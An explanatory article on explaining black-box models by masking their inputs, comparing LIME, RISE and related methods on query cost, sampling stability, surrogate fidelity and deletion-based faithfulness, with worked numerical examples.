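# Explaining black-box models by masking their inputs: deletion-based faithfulness and the number of model queries

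## What it means to explain a model by masking its input

Masking methods are techniques for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on to produce a particular output. A researcher hides some parts of the input, runs the model on what remains, records the output, and repeats this many times with different parts hidden. If the output drops whenever one part is hidden, that part probably mattered. The techniques apply to photographs, sentences, medical records and mixtures of these, and they require only the model's outputs.

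Masking a model's input usually produces a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score. Take a model that receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and returns the probability of an enlarged heart. An attribution for one patient might give a high score to the region around the heart, a score near zero to the shoulders, and a negative score to a word in the notes that lowered the probability. This is a local explanation because it covers one prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 published methods that work by removing parts of the input. Three choices specify each method: how it removes a part, which quantity it measures (such as the predicted probability or the model's error), and how it summarises the measurements. Most of the 26 return scores,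 but some return only a short list of the parts that matter.

### Why someone may have only the outputs

Someone with full access to a neural network can also compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, or inspect the network's internal activations. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a person can only design inputs, submit them and study the outputs.

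Customers of a commercial model can normally only send it inputs and read its outputs, and so can most outsiders who want to check one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own staff may have full access, while external researchers work through the deployed system. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that companies' reasons for restricting access include protecting trade secrets and private data. They add that even an ordinary programming interface (API) gives outsiders enough to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model. Some people who could inspect a model's internals also use masking, because the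 same procedure works for every architecture they want to compare.

Masking methods usually need the model to return a number, such as the probability of a given answer, because a one-word answer can't show a slight change when part of the input is removed. Casper and colleagues classify access to such probabilities as grey-box, a step above black-box. The masking literature defines outputs more loosely, to include any score the model returns.

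Commercial interfaces do not always return a score. Microsoft's documentation for the o3 generation of reasoning models lists log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text) as unsupported. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that a request for log probabilities succeeded on GPT-5.4 and failed on GPT-5.4-mini. Someone without a score can query the model 20 times with the same masked input and count how often the answer is the same, but this takes 20 times as many queries and still gives only a rough estimate.

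Casper and colleagues doubt that masking is worth much as a way to explain a model. They argue that with black-box access, one can attribute a decision to parts of the input only by changing the input and watching the output, and that these attributions are often misleading about what caused the decision. This is a serious objection, and it is why researchers try to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of judging it by whether it looks sensible.

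### Units, masks and baselines

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a woman with a red umbrella and the question "What colour is the umbrella?", and gives the answer "red" a probability of 0.90. To explain this probability, a researcher first divides the input into units, each of which the method switches on or off as a whole. A grid can divide the photograph into 16 square patches, the number that *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) uses for most of its images. Each of the question's five words is also a unit, which makes 21 in total. The procedure treats patches and words the same way.

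A mask is then a list of 21 zeros and ones, with a one for each unit to keep and a zero for each unit to remove. Since most models cannot run on an input with holes in it, something has to fill the gap, and the filling is called the baseline. Write $x_i$ for the original content of unit $i$, $r_i$ for its baseline and $z_i$ for its entry in the mask. The masked input $\tilde{x}$ is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } z_i = 1 \\ r_i & \text{if } z_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

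A mask of all ones gives back the original photograph and question, and the probability of 0.90. A mask that removes the patches with the umbrella in them might bring the probability down to 0.20, and one that removes a patch of pavement might leave it at 0.89. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is the one a masking method looks for.)

The researcher chooses the units to mask, and the explanation can't be more detailed than those units. In an image, the units may be square patches or superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour that tend to follow the edges of objects. In text, they may be words, phrases or the word fragments that language models process. In a recorded signal they may be stretches of time, and in a patient's record they may be fields such as temperature and heart rate.

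The baseline needs to be chosen carefully, because none of the usual options is quite the same as absence. Covert and colleagues list those in use: zeros (which are black pixels in many image formats), a default such as grey, a blurred copy of the region, new content from a generative model, or values drawn from other examples in the dataset. For text, Parcalabescu and Frank substitute a special mask token, a placeholder used in training some language models. Blur leaves large smooth shapes such as mountains recognisable, so some of the information remains. Black pixels are also content, unless the model was trained to treat them as missing. For example, a black patch over a red umbrella could pass for a black umbrella. The drop in the model's output then combines the effect of removing the red umbrella with the effect of adding something black, and further masking with the same baseline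 cannot separate them.

### Why every method has to sample

Each unit is either kept or removed, so $K$ units allow $2^K$ different masks. The umbrella example has $2^{21}$, or 2,097,152. With 40 units there are more than one trillion, and a computer that scored a thousand masked inputs per second would need about 35 years to score them all.

One way to avoid this is to remove one unit at a time and compare each result with the original, which takes 22 runs of the model in the example. But this method misses interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more units being present together. Suppose the umbrella fills two patches and either is enough for the answer "red". Removing one patch changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get a score of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the two together.

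To catch such cases, a method has to try combinations, and since it cannot try them all, it tries a sample. Covert and colleagues show that several of the best-known summaries would need all $2^K$ subsets for an exact answer, so in practice they are approximated. The samples are small. For $p$ units, Parcalabescu and Frank draw $2p+1$ masks, which would be 43 for the 21 units in the example. Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, a method for inputs of several types, draw 800, or about one in every 2,600 of the possible masks for 21 units. Because the masks are sampled, two runs on the same input can give somewhat different scores, and much of the work on these methods concerns which masks to draw and what to do with the results.

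### Three ways of combining an image with text

Researchers call each type of input a modality, and the umbrella example has two. A model's fusion design is where and how it combines its modalities. Three designs are common.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, having trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a separate network does the same for the text. CLIP combines the two only at the end, where it outputs a measure of how well the vectors match. Because CLIP does not answer questions directly, Qin and colleagues attach a candidate answer to the question and use the matching score for the whole text as the output.

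LXMERT, a 2019 model for answering questions about images, mixes the modalities much earlier. It also has an image encoder and a language encoder, but cross-attention layers connect them. Attention updates the representation of one element with information from others, and in cross-attention that information comes from the other modality. The representation of the word "umbrella" can therefore include information from the patches that show an umbrella, well before the model scores the possible answers.

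Most current vision-language models follow a third design. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is a simple example. An image encoder converts the photograph into a sequence of image tokens, which are vectors of the same form as those that represent pieces of text. A language model takes the image tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer word by word. The natural score to explain is the probability of the word "red", so a masking method needs the log probabilities that some commercial interfaces do not return.

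A masking method can treat all three designs the same way, since it uses only their inputs and a score. The resulting explanations may not be equally good, however, because in CLIP a word and an image patch can affect each other's contribution only through the final comparison, whereas in the other two designs they can do so at many points in the computation.

### What an explanation costs

Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed studies of explanation for multimodal models. They found few attempts to use methods that treat the model as a black box, and those attempts often had high computational costs. "Cost" can mean at least four things, and papers do not always distinguish them.

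A query is one masked input scored by the model. A forward call is one run of the model, which can process a batch of inputs at once. To explain an LXMERT prediction, Qin and colleagues use 800 masked inputs in batches of 32, which takes 800 queries but only 25 forward calls. Running the same inputs one at a time would take 800 forward calls and produce the same explanation.

Running time depends on the hardware and the size of the model, and it includes work that involves no queries, such as cutting the image into regions. Price is a separate measure, because commercial providers typically charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists a price of 1.25 US dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens, though newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. At those prices, 800 queries with masked inputs of 1,000 tokens each would cost one dollar for the input, and 500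 tokens of billable reasoning before each answer would add four dollars. Putting 32 inputs in a batch does not reduce the number of tokens.

Mixing up these measures can make one method look much more efficient than another. Qin and colleagues report that LEMON reduced "black-box evaluations" by a factor of 35 to 67 compared with two earlier methods. The factor of 35 comes from forward calls on CLIP, which averaged 96,030 for MM-SHAP and 2,714 for LEMON. The two methods had similar running times, at 9.8 and 7.5 seconds.

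The figure of 2,714 matches neither 800 queries nor 25 forward calls, and Qin and colleagues do not explain it. It looks like a running total of forward calls. If a counter rises by 27 with each explanation and is never reset over 200 explanations, its readings have a mean of 2,713.5 and a standard deviation of 1,559, and the published values are 2,714 and 1,559. The LXMERT figures fit the same pattern to the last printed digit, with 51 calls per explanation. If this inference is right, LEMON needed 27 forward calls to explain a CLIP prediction and MM-SHAP needed roughly 955. Batching could explain much of that gap, because a program that submits masked inputs one at a time makes 32 times as many forward calls as one that submits them 32 at a time, for the same number of queries.

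The number of queries is often the main limit on what an outsider can do. Goyal and colleagues treat it as a separate resource from how much of the model's internals an auditor can see. In their simulated audits for detecting lies by language models, the auditor had between 100 and 3,000 queries per model. At 800 queries per explanation, even 3,000 queries would be enough to explain only three predictions.

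### Matching the outputs and ranking the units

Many masking methods record the black box's outputs on masked versions of one input, then fit a simple model, called a local surrogate, to approximate them. The surrogate's weights serve as the attribution scores. Surrogate fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's on masked inputs. Deletion faithfulness measures how quickly the black box's output falls as one removes units in order of their claimed importance.

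An explanation can do well on surrogate fidelity and badly on deletion faithfulness, or the reverse. Suppose a surrogate ranks the umbrella patches first but predicts that removing them will lower the probability by 0.1, when it really falls by 0.7. Its fidelity is poor, but its deletion faithfulness does not suffer, because deletion uses only the order of the units and the order was right. A surrogate may also closely fit the sampled masks, most of which remove many units at once, and still misjudge which single unit should be removed first. Qin and colleagues use a measure of fit to help set how much weight the surrogate gives to each modality's changes, and a deletion score to compare LEMON with other methods. Methods that never fit a surrogate have no surrogate fidelity to report, so comparisons that include them need another measure, usually deletion.

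## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known method for fitting a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one input, so a linear model can approximate it there.

### The procedure

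Take the photograph of the red umbrella and its question again, with $K = 21$ units. LIME draws $N$ masks at random and fills the removed units with a baseline. It runs the black box on each masked input and records the probability of "red". Each masked input gets a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the masks:

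$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the mask's entry for unit $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that unit, and $w_0$ is the intercept, the surrogate's output with every unit removed. A weight of 0.35 means that keeping the unit raises the surrogate's output by 0.35. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi(z^{(j)})\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}^{(j)}) - g(z^{(j)})\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

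Here $z^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th mask, $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$ is the masked input it produces, and $f(\tilde{x}^{(j)})$ is the black box's output on that input. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one query. The factor $\pi(z^{(j)})$ sets how much that error counts, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated surrogates.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the closeness weight to $\pi = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance from the original and $\sigma$, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls with distance. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the exact formula in the official image software. With the software's default settings, a mask has a weight of 0.995 if it removes one of 21 units, 0.50 if it removes half the units, and 0.05 if it removes 18 of the 21.

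For the penalty, Ribeiro and colleagues put a hard limit on the number of units with non-zero weights, so that a person can take in the explanation. Finding the best such model exactly is intractable, so they select the units with lasso, a form of regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and then refit the selected ones by least squares. According to the documentation for the official software, *lime package*, the default is instead ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights a little but keeps them. The default limit for images is 100,000 units, which is no limit in practice.

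To test whether LIME finds the words a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained product-review classifiers that relied on at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because the prediction often stayed the same.

### What the number of samples controls

With 21 units the surrogate has 22 unknowns, so determining them takes at least 22 queries. (Ridge regression gives an answer with fewer, but the penalty then determines whatever the data don't.) If the black box were exactly additive, 22 suitable queries would recover the weights exactly and more would add nothing. LIME needs hundreds or thousands because real models are not additive. The model's output on each masked input then includes some effect that no set of weights can reproduce, so the fitted weights depend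 on which masks LIME drew. A larger sample reduces this dependence.

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, without the ridge penalty, the weights approach a fixed limit as $N$ grows. The number of samples needed to guarantee an error below $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so the sampling error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and halving it takes four times as many queries. The bound is too large to help in choosing $N$, because it also contains the seventh power of the number of units and, at the default kernel width, a factor of about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

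The surrogate that LIME converges to can itself be wrong, and more queries do not fix that. Suppose the probability of "red" is 0.90 when at least one of the two umbrella patches is visible and 0.20 when both are gone, and suppose for simplicity that all masks count equally. The best linear fit gives each patch a weight of 0.35, with an intercept of 0.375. This improves on removing one patch at a time, which gave both a score of zero. But the surrogate predicts 0.375 with both patches removed, 0.725 with one removed and 1.075 with neither removed. Each prediction is off by 0.175, and the last is above the maximum possible probability. Using more masks reduces the standard error of the 0.35 weight from about 0.035 with 100 masks to 0.011 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 4,000, but it does not reduce the 0.175 error in the predictions.

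Garreau and Mardaoui worked out a case in which the distortion is worse. Their black box outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels, LIME gives each of them a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With four superpixels, each weight is about one eighth, although hiding any one of the four changes the output from 1 to 0. These weights would predict the effect of hiding a superpixel poorly, but they would still be useful for ranking superpixels, since those outside the shape get weights near zero.

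Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that for a linear model on tables of numbers, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's true coefficients. For models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do, LIME produces misleading artefacts even with unlimited samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the surrogate's fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user. The official software returns a measure of this fit, $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the two-patch example, it would be 0.67.

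### Default sample sizes and differences between runs

The number of samples varies within the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their experiments on product reviews and 5,000 in a timing test, where explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. The software defaults to 5,000 samples for a row of a table and 1,000 for an image, in batches of ten, so explaining an image takes 1,000 queries in 100 forward calls.

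Making fewer queries speeds LIME up, since running the black box takes most of the time, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *BayLIME* that it also makes repeated explanations of the same prediction agree less. Explanations vary a lot even with the usual number of samples. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples each time, and found that only three features were in the top five in every run.

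In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied $N$ from 100 to 8,000 while explaining a classifier of scanned documents. They repeated each explanation with fresh masks and computed the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when two runs put the units in the same order. Agreement rose with $N$, but more slowly when the page was divided into more units. The average correlation was 0.975 for a plain grid of 16 squares and 0.432 for LIME's default superpixels, which cut a page of text into many irregular fragments.

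The choice of units also affected what the explanations showed. Many of the documents carry a code that identifies their category. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME ranked the code first in 15 when the units were blocks of text. When the units were superpixels from another standard algorithm, LIME ranked the code in the top five in only 5 of those 15.

Across the ways of dividing the page, $R^2$ ranged from 0.218 to 0.571, so even the best surrogates left over 40% of the variation unexplained. The division with the highest $R^2$, which treated each block of text as a unit and the rest of the page as one more, also had the worst deletion score. Comparing scores across different sets of units is a little rough, but this is an example of high surrogate fidelity with low deletion faithfulness.

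Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute much of the instability to the closeness weights. They explained 100 photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the average overlap was about 0.4 on the Jaccard index (the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one), so two runs shared only about 11 of their top 20. In their version of the formula, the distance grows with the number of removed units. At a kernel width of 0.25, a mask that removes half of 20 units has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Almost every query then has almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty dominates.

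GLIME-Binomial builds LIME's weights into the sampling. It draws masks close to the original more often and weights every query equally. Its explanations became stable with 200 to 400 samples.

I would not read too much into that comparison.

The official software uses cosine distance, which gives a mask with half the units removed a weight of 0.50, so users who keep the defaults should see a milder version of the problem. If the experiments followed the sampling formula as printed, GLIME-Binomial at a kernel width of 0.25 removed each unit with a probability of about one in nine million. Nearly every query would then be the original photograph, and the explanations would agree with one another but not show which units matter. The results at wider kernels, where GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME, are better evidence for the method.

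### A good average can hide a poor fit at the input

A surrogate's fidelity depends on where one measures it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two interleaved crescents of points, then picked 50 locations where the network gave each crescent a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. He drew 3,000 random points around each location to fit a surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. Each surrogate was a logistic regression, a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1.

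Burger measured the average squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's, written $D(g, f)$. He also compared it with the error $D(r, f)$ of a crude reference $r$, which always predicts the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. Target-model skill is

$$\text{TMS} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative score means worse.

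| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Average squared difference | Target-model skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall figure is an average of the three regions, weighted by their share of the points. Since only 4.3% of the points lie close to the explained input, the large error there barely affects the average. At the explained input itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Burger chose inputs on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes quickly, so the gap may well be smaller for inputs farther from the boundary.

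The same thing can happen with masks, and the imbalance is greater. The image software keeps each unit with probability one half, so with 21 units, fewer than one mask in 1,300 removes three units or fewer. A sample of 1,000 will often contain none of these masks. The closeness weights hardly help, because such a mask gets only about twice the weight of one that removes half the units. Yet a deletion curve starts by removing just a few units, and a user who asks what would happen without the umbrella is also asking about a small change. Ribeiro and colleagues' original scheme first draws at random how many units to keep, which produces small removals far more often.

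In another experiment, Burger used LIME's fitting procedure with 1,500 samples to explain 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census records. Repeating the sampling changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature's values among the samples, which breaks up the usual combinations, changed it in 20.4%. The surrogates' average squared error on nearby real records barely changed, from 0.00642 before shuffling to 0.00656 after. Two surrogates can therefore fit about equally well but disagree about which feature matters most, and their fidelity is then no reason to prefer either.

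### Replacing the straight line with a spline

Fitting a more flexible surrogate can reduce the error from the linear form. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses multivariate adaptive regression splines, which join straight segments at bends. The splines are built from hinge functions such as $\max(0, x - t)$, which is zero until the feature $x$ reaches $t$ and then rises linearly. The fitting procedure selects the hinges and can multiply them to represent interactions between features.

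They combine the spline with N-ball sampling. LIME samples widely and then gives distant samples little weight. N-ball sampling instead picks a random direction from the input and a random distance, with the distances distributed so that samples concentrate where the weights would be large.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the method on five tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths. On average, its error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, a 2023 method unrelated to Qin and colleagues' method of the same name. The 2023 method uses N-ball sampling with a linear surrogate, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Because the sampling is the same in both methods, the 32% reduction is roughly the effect of replacing the linear surrogate with a spline. The linear surrogate did better in a few settings.

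Splines take more computation to fit than a linear model, and Shrestha and colleagues do not give the number of queries per explanation. Their results may not apply to masking. A mask entry is either 0 or 1, and a straight line passes through any two points, so bending the line for a single unit does not improve the fit. Splines could help only through products of hinges, which can represent interactions between units. With 21 units, a surrogate with a term for every pair would have 232 unknowns instead of 22 and would need at least 232 queries, although a spline fit keeps only some of these terms.

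### Making the altered inputs more realistic

Changing the surrogate does not help if the black box's outputs on masked inputs are misleading. A photograph with black patches is unlike anything in most training sets, so a model's output on it may reveal little about the model's behavior on ordinary photographs. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) therefore replaces masking with neural samplers, generative models that produce realistic variations of the input.

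One of POMELO's samplers is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers and can run exactly in reverse. Moving the numbers partway towards a random point and running the network backwards gives a different but plausible image. Another sampler uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with some randomness. Both samplers change the whole image a little, so a list of zeros and ones can no longer describe the change. POMELO instead scores each region from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the original, and fits LIME's linear surrogate to those scores.

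Ademi and colleagues explained a classifier of hair colour in photographs of celebrities. They measured how unusual images were compared with the training photographs. Ordinary photographs scored 413 and the flow's variations 398. Photographs with blacked-out regions scored 717, higher than a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, which scored 640. Blacking out regions also pushed the classifier towards the answer "black hair", so the baseline itself added evidence for that answer.

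The explanations from neural samplers overlapped better with regions that people had marked as hair. This shows that they match human expectations, but not that they are faithful to the model. The deletion results did not settle whether they were more faithful, because each sampler tended to do best when the test replaced pixels the same way the sampler did.

POMELO used 800 queries per explanation, the same as the LIME runs in the comparison. Producing 1,000 inputs took longer, at about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary masking. Someone who wants to try a different division into regions can reuse the same samples and outputs without new queries. But the method also needs a trained generative model, and training one requires the black box's training data or something similar, which an outsider may not have.

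Realistic samples also preserve the correlations in the data. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond person has blue eyes. The sampler would change hair and eyes together, so the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier looked only at the hair. They regard this as useful for finding spurious patterns in a dataset, but it is an error for someone who wants to know which parts of the image the model used. Masking the eyes separately would avoid that error.

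## RISE and the deletion curve

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) turns a model's outputs into scores by averaging, whereas LIME uses regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced RISE for image classifiers, along with two tests of an explanation, deletion and insertion, which researchers now also apply to methods that work quite differently.

### Averaging random masks

RISE scores a pixel by averaging the model's outputs over the random masks that kept that pixel. If the probability of "goldfish" tends to be high when a certain part of a photograph is visible, the pixels there get high scores. To compute this, RISE multiplies each mask by the output it produced and adds up the results:

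$$S_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}^{(j)})\, z_i^{(j)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $N$ is the number of masks, $f(\tilde{x}^{(j)})$ is the model's output on the $j$-th masked image, and $z_i^{(j)}$ is the value of that mask at pixel $i$. The constant $p$ is the probability of keeping a given part of the image, and Petsiuk and colleagues set it to one half.

Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability one half. They enlarge the grid until it is slightly bigger than the image, smoothing the edges between cells, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random position. Multiplying the image by this mask sets some areas to zero and dims others. Because the cell edges fall in a different place in each mask, the final map can show finer detail than a fixed grid of 49 squares. Masking each pixel separately would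 work poorly because scattered changes to single pixels can shift a classifier's output sharply, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50{,}176}$ such masks.

In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the classifier ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. RISE can also explain outputs other than class probabilities. They applied it to a captioning model by recording the probability of the next word, such as "horse" or "carriage", on each masked image.

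RISE is closer to a linear surrogate than it looks. Covert and colleagues point out that, apart from the smoothing, a RISE score is the model's mean output when a pixel is included. Suppose the masks keep each unit independently with probability one half, and an unweighted linear fit gives unit $i$ the weight $w_i$. With unlimited masks, $w_i$ is the mean output with the unit minus the mean output without it. The overall mean $\bar{f}$ lies halfway between those two, so

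$$S_i = \bar{f} + \tfrac{1}{2}w_i$$

RISE and the linear fit then rank the units identically, but their scores differ. A unit with no effect gets a weight of zero from the linear fit and a score of $\bar{f}$ from RISE.

With a limited number of masks, the regression has an advantage over RISE because it accounts for the other units that each mask kept. If the model were exactly additive, a linear fit would need only a few queries, and RISE's averages would still be noisy after that many. RISE's formula also adds noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. Suppose a model returned 0.5 for every input, so that no pixel mattered. Out of 4,000 on-off masks, about 2,000 would keep any given pixel, give or take 32, so the scores would still vary by about 1.6%.

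Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks to explain the VGG16 classifier and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and that the maps are still sometimes noisy.

### Removing the most important parts first

Researchers commonly judged explanations of image classifiers by checking whether the highlighted area fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road. An explanation that highlights the road would then describe the classifier correctly but get a lower score.

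The deletion test removes pixels in order of their score in the explanation, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. These outputs form the deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the explanation gives the highest scores to the pixels the model relied on.

The idea is older than RISE. Bach and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), flipped single black or white pixels in order of relevance. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to regions of colour photographs and defined the AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and compared each type of explanation with a random order. On one of their three datasets, gradient-based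 explanations did worse than the random order.

Write $h_0$ for the output on the original input and $h_k$ for the output after $k$ of $K$ removal steps. With straight lines between the points, the area under the deletion curve is

$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

and the AOPC is the average drop:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(h_0 - h_k\bigr)$$

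**A lower deletion area is better, and a higher AOPC is better.** Papers may call either one a faithfulness score, so it is worth checking the direction before comparing numbers. The two are linked by

$$\text{deletion area} = h_0 - \text{AOPC} + \frac{h_0 - h_K}{2K}$$

If the test continues until the whole input is removed, $h_0$ and $h_K$ are the same for every order of removal, so the order with the smallest deletion area also has the largest AOPC.

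The AOPC formula above divides by $K$, following *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024). Samek and colleagues also include the step at which nothing has been removed and divide by $K+1$, which makes the AOPC smaller.

Insertion starts with everything removed from the input and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area under the curve is better. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, notes in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that this is equivalent to deleting the least important parts first. The equivalence is exact only when both tests use the same baseline, but in RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant and start insertion from a blurred photograph. They explain that on a plain background, the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blur works badly for deletion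 because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

They compared RISE with three other methods on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The results for ResNet50 were as follows.

| Method | Queries per explanation | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 441 | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |
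| Grad-CAM | uses internals | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |

The sliding window covers a 64 by 64 pixel square and moves 8 pixels between queries, which gives 441 positions. Grad-CAM is a white-box method that uses gradients.

RISE did best on both tests, but it used eight times as many queries as LIME, so the table does not show which would do better with the same number. On VGG16, where RISE used four times as many, its deletion area was 0.0980 and LIME's was 0.1014. That gap of 0.0034 is not much larger than the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs, 0.0025. The insertion scores were further apart, at 0.6663 for RISE and 0.6167 for LIME. As with POMELO's samplers, the choice of baseline may also have helped RISE, because its masks dim pixels to zero and the deletion test also sets them to zero.

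### A worked example with four units

A small example shows what the deletion score rewards. Suppose an input has two image units, A and B, and two text units, C and D. Each is 1 if present and 0 if removed, and the model's output is

$$f = 3AC + B + 0.5D$$

The term $3AC$ is an interaction. Image region A adds 3 to the output only if word C is also present. For example, a picture of an umbrella might help with a question only if the question mentions the umbrella. With all inputs present, the output is 4.5.

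There are only 16 possible masks, so one can fit a linear surrogate to all of them, weighting each mask equally. Keeping A adds 3 when C is present and nothing when C is absent. C is present in half the masks, so A gets a weight of 1.5, and by the same reasoning so does C. The weights of B and D are 1 and 0.5, and the intercept is −0.75. RISE would score A and C at 2.25, B at 2 and D at 1.75. Both methods therefore remove A and C first, in either order, then B, then D.

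Removing A destroys the interaction, and the output falls from 4.5 to 1.5. Removing C next changes nothing, because C contributed only through A. Removing B brings the output down to 0.5, and removing D brings it to 0. The four drops, each measured from the original 4.5, are 3, 3, 4 and 4.5, so

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{3 + 3 + 4 + 4.5}{4} = 3.625$$

The second step was wasted. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 1 and removing D lowers it by 0.5, but removing C has no effect, so C should go last. The order A, B, D, C gives cumulative drops of 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 and an AOPC of 4.0, the highest possible.

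| Order of importance | Output after each removal | AOPC (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D (linear fit and RISE) | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 3.625 | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| A, B, D, C (best for deletion) | 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 2.63, 1.25, 0.38, 0 | 3.44 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The order from the linear fit beats the random average by about 0.19, only a third of the best order's improvement. Six of the 24 possible orders do better than the linear fit. More queries would not close the gap, because the fit already used every possible mask. A better way of computing the weights would not help either. A and C are interchangeable in the model, so any method that preserves this symmetry must give them equal scores, which places them next to each other in the ranking. No order that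 keeps A and C together has an AOPC above 3.625.

Removing word C alone lowers the model's score by 3 of its 4.5 points, yet the order A, B, D, C makes C the least important word if read as a ranking of importance. We therefore can't conclude that this order is the better explanation. A deletion order only shows which unit to remove next, given those already removed, whereas an additive weight averages a unit's effect over many combinations of the others. The two give the same ranking when the model is additive but can differ when units interact.

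Insertion gives the opposite result. After A is restored, restoring C helps most, because A and C together add 3. The order A, C, B, D is the best for insertion, whereas A, B, D, C does worse than a random order. So in this example no ranking can be best on both tests.

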